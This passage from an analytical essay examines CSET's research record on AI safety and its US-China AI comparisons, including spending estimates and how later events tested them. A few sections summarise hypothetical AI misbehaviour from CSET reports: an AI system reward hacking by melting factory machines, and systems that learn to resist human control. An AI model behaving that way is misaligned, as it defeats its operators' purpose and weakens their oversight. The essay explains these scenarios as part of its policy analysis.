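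The concern about misuse changed little with either renaming, as one would expect, because it fits security language most easily. The Commerce Department did not name loss of control among the risks its centre would examine, but the British institute continued to study it and in July 2025 launched a fund of about £15 million for AI alignment research.

The British case also complicates the co-option argument. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the institute for relying on capability evaluations, but the redefinition they object to began among people who called their work safety. The institute published its own approach to safety cases in August 2024, six months before "security" entered its name.

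## How much of CSET's work before 2023 dealt with catastrophic or frontier risk?

CSET published little before 2023 on catastrophic risk, and even less on AI systems much more capable than those that existed then. Most of its reports were about skilled workers, computer chips, China and cybersecurity. At least seven were about AI safety, mainly accidents, and Toner co-wrote six of them.

### The publication list

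*CSET at Three*, a review of CSET's first three years, counted 165 reports and had long entries on six subjects: the immigration of skilled workers, the American AI workforce, semiconductors, AI and cybersecurity, China, and a map of scientific research built from citations. AI safety had no entry of its own, but it appeared in a selection of six press articles, one of which was an interview with Toner about AI accidents.

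The archive gives a similar impression. CSET's *Publications* and two parts of CSET's *Reports* list 29 items from September and October 2020, July and August 2022, and October to December 2022. The table puts each item in one category, based on the main subject of its title and summary. Anything mainly about China, including translations of Chinese documents, counts under China.

| Subject | Items | Example |
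|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | *Counting AI Research* |
| Talent | 5 | *The Chipmakers*, on the semiconductor workforce |
| Supply chains and trade controls | 3 | *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* |
| Cybersecurity and disinformation | 3 | *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* |
| Military use | 0 | |
| AI safety | 0 | |
| Other | 9 | *Tracking AI Investment* |

This sample is too small to support percentages for the whole archive, so the picture is qualitative. It includes nothing from 2021, when most of the safety papers came out, and its count of zero for military use is plainly unrepresentative, since CSET researchers also worked on how far soldiers can trust AI systems.

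The seven reports on safety do allow a rough estimate of its minimum share, though. They are a 2019 brief on great powers, four introductory briefs and a paper on accidents from 2021, and a study of safety research from February 2022. Six of them had appeared by the end of 2021, a little under 4% of the 165 reports. The share would be somewhat higher if it included papers on hacking machine-learning systems, a topic that overlaps with safety.

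At the end of 2023, CSET compiled *Must Read Research*, a list of the work it most wanted newcomers to read. Excluding translations, the list includes 13 items from before 2023: five on semiconductors, three on talent, three on cybersecurity and two on safety. By then, a year after the release of ChatGPT, interest in safety was much greater, so the list probably gives safety more prominence than a 2022 list would have.

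In July 2019, Toner had already acknowledged CSET's early focus on US–China competition. She told Wiblin and Harris that she would like CSET to think through AI's broader effects on war, comparable to electricity's effects on communications and logistics, but that it had not yet begun that work.

### Accidents between great powers

In its first year, CSET took up one of the funder's main worries. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (December 2019), Imbrie and Kania looked for AI safety measures that the United States, China and Russia might all find useful. They warned that military powers might rush to deploy untested systems to gain an advantage. They also feared that AI systems from different countries would interact unpredictably, and that a crisis could escalate without anyone intending it.

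This is close to Danzig's argument about emergent effects and to the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for funding CSET. Imbrie and Kania also shared Scharre's doubts about the phrase "AI arms race", which they thought could make the problem worse. They pointed out that machine learning is a set of techniques that can improve many military capabilities, not a weapon itself.

CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a companion article in Defense One that CNAS (2020) also promoted, used Poseidon as its example of reckless enthusiasm. Poseidon is an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead that would navigate by itself, and Russia reportedly planned to deploy it by 2027. The article asked readers to imagine that such a drone had lost its way and entered another state's waters. It suggested adding AI safety to the existing American talks with China and Russia on cybersecurity, nuclear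 issues and strategic stability.

Imbrie and Kania also recognized that cooperation on safety, while it could prevent accidents, could make machine learning more reliable and so help rivals deploy military AI sooner. That would depend on how much a lack of reliability was holding those rivals back. Help would make a country less dangerous if it was going to field an unreliable weapon anyway, but a country that was waiting for better reliability may field the weapon because of it. They left that question to further research. The problem is a good example of the sign uncertainty that Muehlhauser wrote about a year after CSET published their paper.

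The brief considers extreme outcomes, since escalation between nuclear powers could kill millions. But the danger it describes is that military systems with particular jobs might malfunction or confuse an adversary. CSET later published another brief related to great-power restraint, on how states could verify that others were complying with AI arms control. Like the 2019 brief, it concerned military systems.

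### The concepts of AI safety

In March 2021 CSET began a series called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, written by Toner and Tim Rudner, a machine-learning researcher. The series explains to policymakers why engineers cannot give the same guarantees for machine learning as for an aircraft. Its overview divides the resulting problems into robustness, assurance and specification.

A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. Assurance means that people can monitor the system and understand what it is doing. Specification means telling the system what its designers want, which is difficult because many human intentions are hard to express in precise, mathematical language. Two more briefs that month covered robustness and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and one in December covered specification.

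Researchers who worry about a future AI system escaping human control study the same three problems. If designers cannot specify what they want or see what a system is doing, the consequences get worse as the system becomes more capable. The overview, however, gives a more ordinary reason for concern, that failures will do more harm as machine learning spreads into places where safety matters. It doesn't mention extinction. It covers machine learning as a whole, with examples such as image classification and self-driving cars, and doesn't single out general-purpose models.

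### Twelve accidents

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, July 2021) is the fullest treatment of what could go wrong. It uses the same three categories and illustrates them with 12 invented scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. All the scenarios involve technology that already existed or that Arnold and Toner expected soon.

The scenario closest to global catastrophe involves missile defence. A new American system scans for launches and can fire interceptors by itself, because a few seconds' delay may mean a miss. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare, and the system mistakes it for a series of missiles and fires. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. The scenario ends there and gives no death toll. It resembles the accidental nuclear war that Muehlhauser had described seven months earlier.

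Another scenario illustrates reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats the purpose. A chip manufacturer tells its software to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The software makes the factory's lithography machines overheat until they melt. With no chips to package, the line never starts, so it never stops unexpectedly, and the company goes bankrupt. Writers on AI catastrophe have long told stories with this structure, usually about a system powerful enough to devastate the whole world, but Arnold and Toner limit the damage to one company.

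They come closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on why people might be unable to intervene. The system may act too fast, have a poor interface, or resist being controlled, either because someone designed it to or because it learned to in training. They give learned resistance half a sentence. In the scenario that follows, an autopilot counteracts the pilots' commands because of a stabilising feature its designers chose, and the plane crashes into a hotel.

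In the worst scenarios apart from the missile exchange, hundreds of people die. Arnold and Toner argue that such accidents will become more common as AI spreads. They expect accidents to be more likely or more harmful under competitive pressure, in complex or very fast systems, when users are untrained or distracted, and where many machines rely on the same model. They recommend that the government collect reports of accidents and near misses, fund safety research, develop standards and a national testbed, and work with other countries. They suggest that it might even cooperate with China on preventing accidents, since China faces the same risks.

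Arnold and Toner thought that future versions of AI might be less prone to accidents, though they saw no guarantee of it. They worried that organisations would install the fragile systems of 2020 everywhere and keep them for decades, as banks and government agencies have kept software from the 1960s. The danger they described grows as more places use AI, whereas in the worst cases described by CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, it grows with what AI can do, so a system that worked very well could be more dangerous than one that often failed.

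### GPT-3 and the limits of computing power

CSET studied frontier risk at least once before the phrase became common. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a leading language model that could write about almost anything. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova tested how useful the model would be to someone running a disinformation campaign.

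CSET researchers gave GPT-3 six kinds of task, including writing many short messages on a theme, rewriting a news story with a slant, and composing posts meant to divide social groups. It wrote effective text for a range of these tasks, and CSET reported that it did best when working with a human. In a survey experiment, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected.

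Because of the selection, the survey measured what a person and the model could do together, which is probably how a real propagandist would work. The experiment is weaker evidence about lasting effects, since someone who changes an answer right after reading five messages may change it back within a week.

The study used a method that became central to frontier safety. The researchers took a new general-purpose model, chose a harmful use and measured how much the model helped. Testers later did the same for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Disinformation is harmful, but it falls well short of the catastrophes that Open Philanthropy feared, and in this study a human operator is always in charge.

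In *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022, Lohn and Musser examined the growth of such models. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They calculated that if this continued, a single training run would cost more than the annual output of the US economy by about 2026. They concluded that the trend could not last, because of its cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of running so many chips together, and that future progress would have to rely more on other improvements.

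This paper was about the pace of progress and did not assess catastrophic risk. It was right that nobody could sustain that rate of growth. But an official who read it early in 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, could easily have concluded that AI was about to slow down.

CSET's work on extreme outcomes therefore hardly overlapped with its work on general-purpose models. The papers that raised the possibility of great-power war were about specialised military systems, and the papers about large models discussed propaganda and cost.

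### Measuring research on safety

In CSET's last safety paper before ChatGPT, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) tried to find out how much safety research the world was producing. They used CSET's map of science, which groups papers into clusters based on the papers they cite, to look for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback).

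They first used keywords to find 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. They then read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. Finally, they checked random samples and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total.

AI research as a whole came to more than 1.9 million papers by the same clustering method, so safety made up about 0.8% of the total. The true share could be lower, because some papers in the eight clusters had nothing to do with safety, or higher, because relevant papers were scattered through other clusters. Toner and Acharya called the work exploratory and said only that the share may be below 1%.

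Even within that small share, most papers did not address the danger that worried Open Philanthropy. The three robustness clusters held 6,154 papers, about 40% of the total, and the largest was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail. In a well-known case, a few stickers on a stop sign make a computer read it as a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya suspected that the topic's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems. They were also unsure whether reward learning counted as safety research, since much of it aimed to make robots respond better to their users.

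They put the literature on the more extreme possibilities in an appendix. Their search had found a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly smarter than humans. They judged about 41% of these papers, or roughly 520, relevant to safety. The appendix introduces Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that they credit with turning philosophical worries about AI into technical problems for researchers. They describe both works without arguing for or against them.

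The search terms, which are more revealing than the appendix, include "AI alignment", "corrigibility" (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down) and "wireheading" (a system tampering with its own reward signal). These terms come from research on very capable AI. Toner and Acharya took their categories partly from a review of work on the safety of artificial general intelligence and partly from the topic list for an Open Philanthropy fellowship. They were looking for the kind of safety research Open Philanthropy supported, but most of what they found was of other kinds.

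Two years later, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that 2% of AI research was about safety, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5% for papers by American authors and 1% for China. The rise from under 1% to 2% may be due as much to a different method as to real growth.

CSET published little else like the 2022 study. In the month the study came out, CSET also published a report on foreign workers for new chip factories, a guide to its data on AI companies and a translation of a Chinese plan for the data industry, according to its *February Research Roundup*.

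### Frontier risk after ChatGPT

CSET's focus changed quickly in 2023. In May, it published a primer on generative AI, large language models and foundation models. In October, it published a primer on red-teaming and *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, a workshop report on anticipating and managing risks from frontier AI systems. An explainer on AI and biological risk followed in December.

The biological explainer was a change of subject for CSET. When CSET listed questions for its new biotechnology programme at the start of 2022, the one question about AI was whether it would affect discovery, especially in genomics. CSET also planned to study risky biological research, but did not connect it with AI on that list. By the end of 2023, it had devoted a publication to the possibility that AI might help someone cause an outbreak.

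Other parts of CSET's later work had appeared in its earlier work under different names. CSET had introduced, under the name "specification," the problem that frontier researchers called alignment. Its concern with assurance led naturally to testing models before release. In its paper on accidents, CSET had already called for incident reports, public money for safety research, and shared standards. When the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, CSET pointed to its existing research as context for them.

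In the autumn of 2022, CSET and CNAS held workshops on how standards had developed in finance, worker safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices, and how the lessons could apply to AI. They published the results in November 2023, when governments had begun to look for standards for advanced models.

CSET also paid for technical research through its Foundational Research Grants, a programme on AI's long-term implications for national security. In early 2022, Murdick wrote that he wanted to try partnerships on treaty verification, the assurance of machine-learning systems "at scale", and ways to prevent proliferation. All three would be useful if AI became far more powerful, and the last two apply directly to frontier models. Because the grants paid outside researchers, a count of CSET's own reports understates its interest in these questions. This work was still a small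 part of what a reader in Washington would have seen from CSET.

Even after 2023, frontier risk was one of several subjects CSET studied. The starter guide of December 2023 does not list *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going* among its essential reports on harms and risks. When Toner became interim executive director in 2025, she named the military use of AI, the workforce and competition with China as priorities, and said CSET would also be ready to study new challenges "at the frontiers of AI". She placed its work in "the messy middle" between the claim that AI progress was stalling and the claim that superintelligence would arrive within the decade.

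### Neglect, groundwork or service to its readers

A critic who shared the funder's fears could call this record neglect. The numbers support the charge, and so does a test that Toner recommended in her 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any statement about it and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense, an idea she got from the law professor Ryan Calo. The test works well for showing an official why the United States cannot lock up AI like a new missile. But nobody expects advanced statistics to escape human control, so anyone applying the test would also dismiss the scenario that Open Philanthropy cared about most.

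Still, Toner and her co-authors do not seem to have forgotten that scenario. They searched the scientific literature for "wireheading" and explained to policymakers how a machine can follow its instructions and defeat their purpose. They clearly knew the research on advanced AI, and they selected the parts that also applied to systems already in use.

They may have done so to give officials ideas that would become important later. Later events fit this reading fairly well, since several of Muehlhauser's policy ideas from April 2023, such as incident reporting, are close to what Arnold and Toner had proposed two years earlier. But those recommendations also made sense for AI in cars and hospitals in 2021, so their later usefulness is weak evidence of what CSET intended. *AI Accidents* also left officials only partly prepared, because it explained why a fragile system fails but gave them little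 reason to worry about a highly capable one that works.

CSET may have written what its readers could use. Officials had visas to process and chip factories to subsidise, and CSET chose many of its topics after talking to them. This explains the overall mix of subjects better than the other two readings do, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because CSET could also introduce its readers to new subjects. In *CSET at Three*, CSET says that its freedom to choose topics let it take up semiconductors before their strategic importance was widely recognised.

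CSET had built its reputation on data. It could study the semiconductor industry's factories, machines and trade figures, but nobody had data on advanced AI systems that did not yet exist. The GPT-3 study fits this pattern, because CSET examined a general-purpose model as soon as a capable one was available to test. CSET's preference for questions it could answer with evidence probably limited its work on catastrophe at least as much as its audience's tastes did.

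But CSET also had a way to study what might happen in the future. From mid-2020 it ran Foretell, a public forecasting platform that broke large questions into specific events that people could predict. By early 2022 nearly 2,000 people had made more than 27,000 forecasts on 113 questions about technology and national security. CSET could have used the same approach in a report showing officials which developments to watch for if AI became much more capable, such as a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Such a report would have been speculative, but it would not have required belief in superintelligence. CSET could have afforded to write one in December 2021, when it was nearly three years old and had about $100 million committed.

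## Did EA-funded research make Chinese AI look stronger or weaker?

EA-funded researchers who compared Chinese and American AI directly usually concluded that China was further behind than officials and journalists assumed. China tended to look more formidable in EA-funded studies of a single Chinese activity, such as military purchasing or the acquisition of foreign technology.

CSET published some research that made Chinese AI look stronger and some that made it look weaker, largely with Open Philanthropy's money. The best-known study from before CSET opened came from Allan Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Open Philanthropy's support for the centre doesn't prove that it funded this study, though the study's author thanks Muehlhauser and Toner for their comments.

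### An index of AI potential

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI, with a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in annual output from the core AI industry by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) tried to correct four beliefs that had spread since then: that Chinese AI planning began with this document, that Beijing directed everything from the top, that nobody in China discussed AI safety, and that China was winning an AI arms race.

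To test the last belief, Jeffrey Ding built an "AI Potential Index". He identified four drivers of AI progress, estimated each country's share of the world total of each, and averaged the shares with equal weights.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
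| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; total investment; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as high as the United States on the index and led only in data. Ding used the index to examine a claim by Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, that data mattered enough to put China in the best position. Ding calculated that data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. His own figures give a multiple of about 5.2, since with data weighted *w* and each other driver weighted one, China's total is 48.5 + 20*w* and the American total is 124.6 + 5.5*w*.

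The index depends heavily on what Ding could find numbers for. He used the number of phone users because he had no figure for America's share of the world's data, but it is a poor measure of the text and computer code from which language models learn. His hardware measure included funding for reprogrammable chips but left out graphics processors, although he called these the best option for training AI. The measures also used data from different years. Ding described the result as a first estimate and told readers to look at the relative sizes of the scores, not their exact values.

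That advice was sound, because the gap remains large under a different investment estimate. Ding had two conflicting figures for investment in Chinese AI companies, $2.6 billion and $9.6 billion, and used the lower one. Using the other source for both countries raises China's score from 17 to about 19 and leaves the American score at 33. The larger problem is that the scores measure only inputs. A country with half the chips, experts and companies might still build a system nearly as good as the best one elsewhere, particularly if foreign researchers publish how theirs works.

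### Counting Beijing's research budget

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publicly explain how she reached these figures, and she did not say that the money was for research or that it all came from the government. Commentators nevertheless compared her $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020. An article in The Hill that made this comparison had the headline "America is in an AI fight for its life".

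Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to replace this figure with one that people could check in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a brief written for CSET in its first year. They started from the Chinese finance ministry's 2018 accounts, which list research spending but do not separate out AI, and estimated AI's share from two programmes that publish more detail.

| Type of research | Total spending, 2018 | Assumed AI share | Resulting AI spending |
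|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

For basic research, they searched the titles and abstracts of grants from China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning", and found that 3.1% of the money went to matching projects. The foundation's own categories gave a similar result. For applied research, they read funding calls that described 594 sub-projects. They counted 85 as AI under a broad definition that included anything to do with "smart" systems, autonomy or robotics, and 22 under a narrower one that required the description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a specific AI method. This choice of definition accounts for most of the width of the final range.

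The military figure was close to guesswork. China's finance ministry had not explained 308.8 billion yuan of science spending. Acharya and Arnold assumed that as much as all of it was military, that about 60% of that was research, and that the armed forces spent the same proportion on AI as civilian agencies did. They thought it highly unlikely that all the unexplained money was military, and they rated the result "very low certainty".

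They were much more confident, almost certain, that China's government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. It was probably spending a few billion, the same order of magnitude as the United States, which planned about $1 billion of civilian and $4 billion of military AI research for 2020.

The estimate excludes state-backed investment funds, which Acharya and Arnold thought might, on generous assumptions, have put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018. It also converts yuan at the market exchange rate, although the same money usually buys more research in China. Officials also cannot judge the quality of the research from a budget.

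### Three witnesses in June 2019

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the risks of dealing with China. When it held a hearing on Chinese technology in June 2019, the witnesses on AI were Ding, Toner and Elsa Kania. The commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) introduces Kania as a fellow at CNAS. All three came from organisations that received money from Open Philanthropy at some point. CSET claimed all three as its people in its notice of the hearing, although the commission listed Ding under Oxford.

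According to CSET's notice, Ding told the commission that the United States led in foundational AI, while China had done comparatively well at adopting business applications. Toner described AI as a general-purpose technology, stressed the importance of skilled people and data, and recommended changes to immigration rules and work on technical standards.

Toner explained her reasoning a few weeks later in her interview with Wiblin and Harris. She said commissions like this one tended to think of AI as something like a rocket or an aircraft, which a country can and should keep to itself. But AI researchers post almost all their results online, and companies give away the software that others use to build AI systems. She also expected researchers to resist controls because few of them thought of their work as military. If the government imposed controls anyway, the best researchers might leave,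 some for Canada or Britain and others for their native China or Russia. The United States would then lose the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

She also told the commission that the United States should rely on its liberal democratic values and would never "out-China China". She thought the hype in Washington was somewhat excessive and that it was too early to talk of an arms race. The machine-learning systems of the time were too brittle for a battlefield, where an enemy would try to confuse them. But she didn't dismiss the military's worries, and pointed out that the United States had a history of underestimating how fast China would develop new capabilities.

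Robin Cleveland, vice chairman of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in her opening statement that leadership in these technologies was a matter of economic and "strategic advantage". Toner and Ding gave answers that could make that concern less urgent, but they still described how the United States could stay ahead. CSET titled its notice "Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI".

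The hearing also covered China's repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. According to Air Force Times (2019), Toner testified that the cause was the Chinese government's willingness to repress them, not AI, and that any American response should condemn or punish the repression itself. The article's headline, however, was a question about whether China would "leapfrog" the United States in AI.

### "Years, not months"

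Officials kept asking for this more sceptical view. Ding's list of public appearances includes a second hearing of the same commission in February 2023 and a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that September. Between the two hearings, he, Toner and Jenny Xiao published an essay in Foreign Affairs, their most direct argument against the fear of Chinese AI. Upcarta's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) dates the essay to 2 June.

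*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) responded to an argument against regulating AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned the Senate that rules could slow American companies and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had made similar claims. As early as 2018, Transformer recounts, Mark Zuckerberg had told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind China.

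The essay focuses on large language models. Chinese researchers told its authors that their models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and the essay concludes that China "trails years, not months" behind. It offers several kinds of support:

- WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, and Forbes had praised its size. But it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count.
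- Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it failed at basic maths and translation.
- Of the Chinese models whose chips the authors could identify, 17 used processors from the American company NVIDIA and three used Chinese ones.
- Chinese censorship made chatbots hard to release. One Chinese chief executive joked that they could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

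Draft rules published that April would also have made Chinese developers verify that their training data was true, and the authors thought this could seriously hold companies back. They compared fear of Chinese AI with the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when American officials based policy on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength.

The evidence supports the essay's claim of a large gap in mid-2023. Ding gave a similar estimate for an earlier generation in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, saying that Chinese equivalents of GPT-3 had appeared a year and a half to two years after the original. But the essay did not systematically compare the models. Its estimate of two or three years came from unnamed researchers, and its examples suited its case. It did allow that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

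Like Altman, Toner and her co-authors were arguing for a policy. They wanted Congress to regulate AI, and China's weakness in the field removed an objection. CSET, in its short account of the essay, presents this point as Toner's answer to fears about regulation. It made the case for regulation easier to accept in 2023, but it also made that case depend on China staying behind.

### Reports that pointed the other way

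CSET's work on technology transfer began in its first year with *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), in which Hannas, the former CIA analyst, and Huey-Meei Chang examined how China obtains AI technology from abroad.

Research on how technology reaches China can support opposite conclusions. A counterintelligence officer sees each route as a leak that makes a rival stronger. Toner, Xiao and Ding saw China's dependence on foreign knowledge as a weakness, because a country that copies others slows down when they do. Ding had made a similar point about chips in 2018, writing that China's factories still met less than 13% of its demand for integrated circuits even though it had bought foreign companies, recruited foreign talent and stolen intellectual property. A study of how technology reaches a country cannot by itself show how well that country uses it.

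In a later study, CSET researchers examined more than 18,300 public contracts to learn what China's military, the People's Liberation Army, was buying. The South China Morning Post reported that they concluded it could be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more.

The later study and the 2019 estimate seem to conflict, but both could be correct because they measured different things. The 2019 brief put Chinese military research on AI at no more than $2.7 billion, against $4 billion planned by the Pentagon, while the later study looked at purchases, which include finished equipment. Contracts are better evidence than the leftover line in a national budget because they record actual orders. But they leave out secret purchases, so any total depends on an assumption about what is missing. The researchers also had to decide which equipment counted as AI, and an order for a drone doesn't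 show whether the drone works.

In 2021 CSET also projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award nearly twice as many STEM doctorates a year as American ones. That is an advantage in numbers, but most of those graduates do not work on AI, and some move abroad. In 2022 CSET researchers described Chinese work towards "general" AI, including brain-inspired research, and proposed that the United States monitor it. Of all CSET's China reports, this one came closest to the funder's worry about very capable systems. A survey of institutions and their research plans can show that people are trying to build general AI, but not that they are close.

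All four CSET reports found something worth knowing. They were alarming mainly because each covered an area where China was active or ahead and did not cover the areas where it was behind.

### How the findings travelled

The 2019 spending estimate is a good test of what happens to a careful finding, because it was explicit about its limits. It asked readers to take only a rough order of magnitude from the figures and not to cite the components separately.

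Some journalists used the study as its authors intended. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* compared the estimate with Jamieson's $70 billion and explained that the data were sparse and the findings preliminary. CSET also quotes an MIT Technology Review article that said Chinese spending was "nowhere near existing claims".

CCAS, an Indian research centre that follows China, did worse. Its *China-AI* reported that CSET had put China's civilian AI spending between about $90 million and $2 billion, and its military AI spending at $2.7 billion. The first range covers only basic research, and Acharya and Arnold had given its upper end as 2 billion yuan, or $290 million, not $2 billion. Their range for all civilian AI research was $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. The military figure was their ceiling, which China would have reached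 only if all the unexplained money was military and a tenth of the resulting research budget went to AI. Someone who read only the CCAS version would think that China spent more on military AI research than on civilian, when the original ranges suggest the reverse.

The error made China look more militarised than the source did, though there was no sign of bad faith. People who summarise a study usually want one number, and an upper bound looks like an estimate once the word "to" is dropped.

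The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) took Acharya and Arnold's study to show that China spent much less than the United States on military AI, a comparison they had not studied in any depth. The article then dismissed the result because "all AI is military AI". On that view, no budget figure could be reassuring, since civilian uses of AI in China, such as shopping apps, would also count as part of the threat. An official could treat Toner's description of AI as a general-purpose technology the same way and conclude that the government should worry about all AI.

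Rankings distort the picture in a different way, by hiding the size of the gaps. In Ding's data China had the second-largest commercial AI sector in the world, but it was only about a quarter the size of the American one. His table also shows China ahead in funding for AI start-ups, with a 48% share in 2017, up from about 11% a year earlier. A speechwriter could quote that figure accurately and give the opposite impression from the full index. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* mentions that China won some 900 patents on facial recognition in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. It cites Ding to suggest that the anxiety may be overblown, but most people will have seen only the question in its title.

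Even a reassuring study of China helps make China the standard of comparison. If a think tank often publishes on Chinese budgets, students and weapons, its readers may come to judge American AI policy by whether the United States is ahead rather than whether its systems are safe. Acharya and Arnold cast doubt on Jamieson's frightening figure, but they accepted the premise that American officials needed to know what China was spending. Some officials did need to know, and without this research they would have had Jamieson's figure to go on.

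### The estimates in late 2026

The "years, not months" estimate was out of date within two years. It still had support in July 2024, when a Fortune writer who attended Shanghai's main AI conference agreed with Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, that China was at least two years behind in generative AI (Fortune, 2024). The writer attributed the gap to the limited amount of text on China's closed internet. But in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 only months after o1 appeared.

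Estimates since then have been much lower, but they vary. In May 2025, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, from the security company Recorded Future, put the lag at three to six months. That September, Toner told Wiblin that it was "something like a nine-month gap" and possibly longer, because OpenAI had released stronger models since o1 and no Chinese company had matched them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from 2026, has the lag falling from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. If a Chinese model matches an American one that is about to be replaced, the lag looks short on the day the Chinese model is released and long a few weeks later.

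As of October 2026 the strongest models are still American, but Chinese models are very widely used. Asia Society notes that in April four of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, largely because they were cheap and openly available. Such popularity doesn't amount to technical leadership, but nobody who had read only the 2023 essay would have expected Chinese models to be so widely used.

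The essay's judgement of censorship and regulation has held up worst. Both may have hurt Chinese companies somewhat, but they did not keep them years behind. Fortune's argument about Chinese-language data has held up no better. The essay was right about chips. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, and in 2018 Ding had also found the widest gap in hardware. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, calls computing power China's most significant disadvantage.

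The more alarming forecasts have not been very accurate either. CSET found no evidence of government research spending on the scale of Jamieson's $70 billion, and China has not leapfrogged the United States. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Lin was asked at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He answered "Below 20 percent", and thought even that very optimistic. The claim about the PLA's spending is harder to judge because much of that spending is still secret.

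Toner's 2019 argument has held up better than the 2023 essay she co-wrote. If researchers publish their methods and companies share their software, a rival with good engineers should be able to follow closely, and Chinese companies have done so with far fewer chips. This also weakens the essay's case for regulation. The essay argued that Congress could regulate without much risk because China was far behind, and a senator who accepted that reasoning in 2023 would have had grounds to oppose regulation by 2026. An argument that some rules are worth having even with a competitor only a few months behind would have been harder to make in 2023, but it would not have depended on how fast Chinese companies caught up.

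## Did this work feed the idea of a US–China AI race?

The belief that the US is in an AI race with China was already common in Washington when CSET opened, so EA-funded groups did not start it. They probably had more influence on the chip controls of October 2022, a policy that followed from that belief. People close to the movement also helped shape a later version of the belief, in which one side wins the race permanently by building a powerful enough AI system.

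The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are in a contest to reach decisive AI capability first, and that losing would be disastrous. This goes further than saying the two countries compete, since countries compete over cars and aircraft without expecting ruin for the loser. Much of CSET's work was about competition in that ordinary sense, so its critics and defenders can read the same reports and disagree about whether they fed the race narrative.

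### Why a race could be dangerous

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual one. A race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it makes conflict between states more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because a government that believes its rival has started will want to start too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, and were already looking for ways to talk about AI that would encourage collaboration instead.

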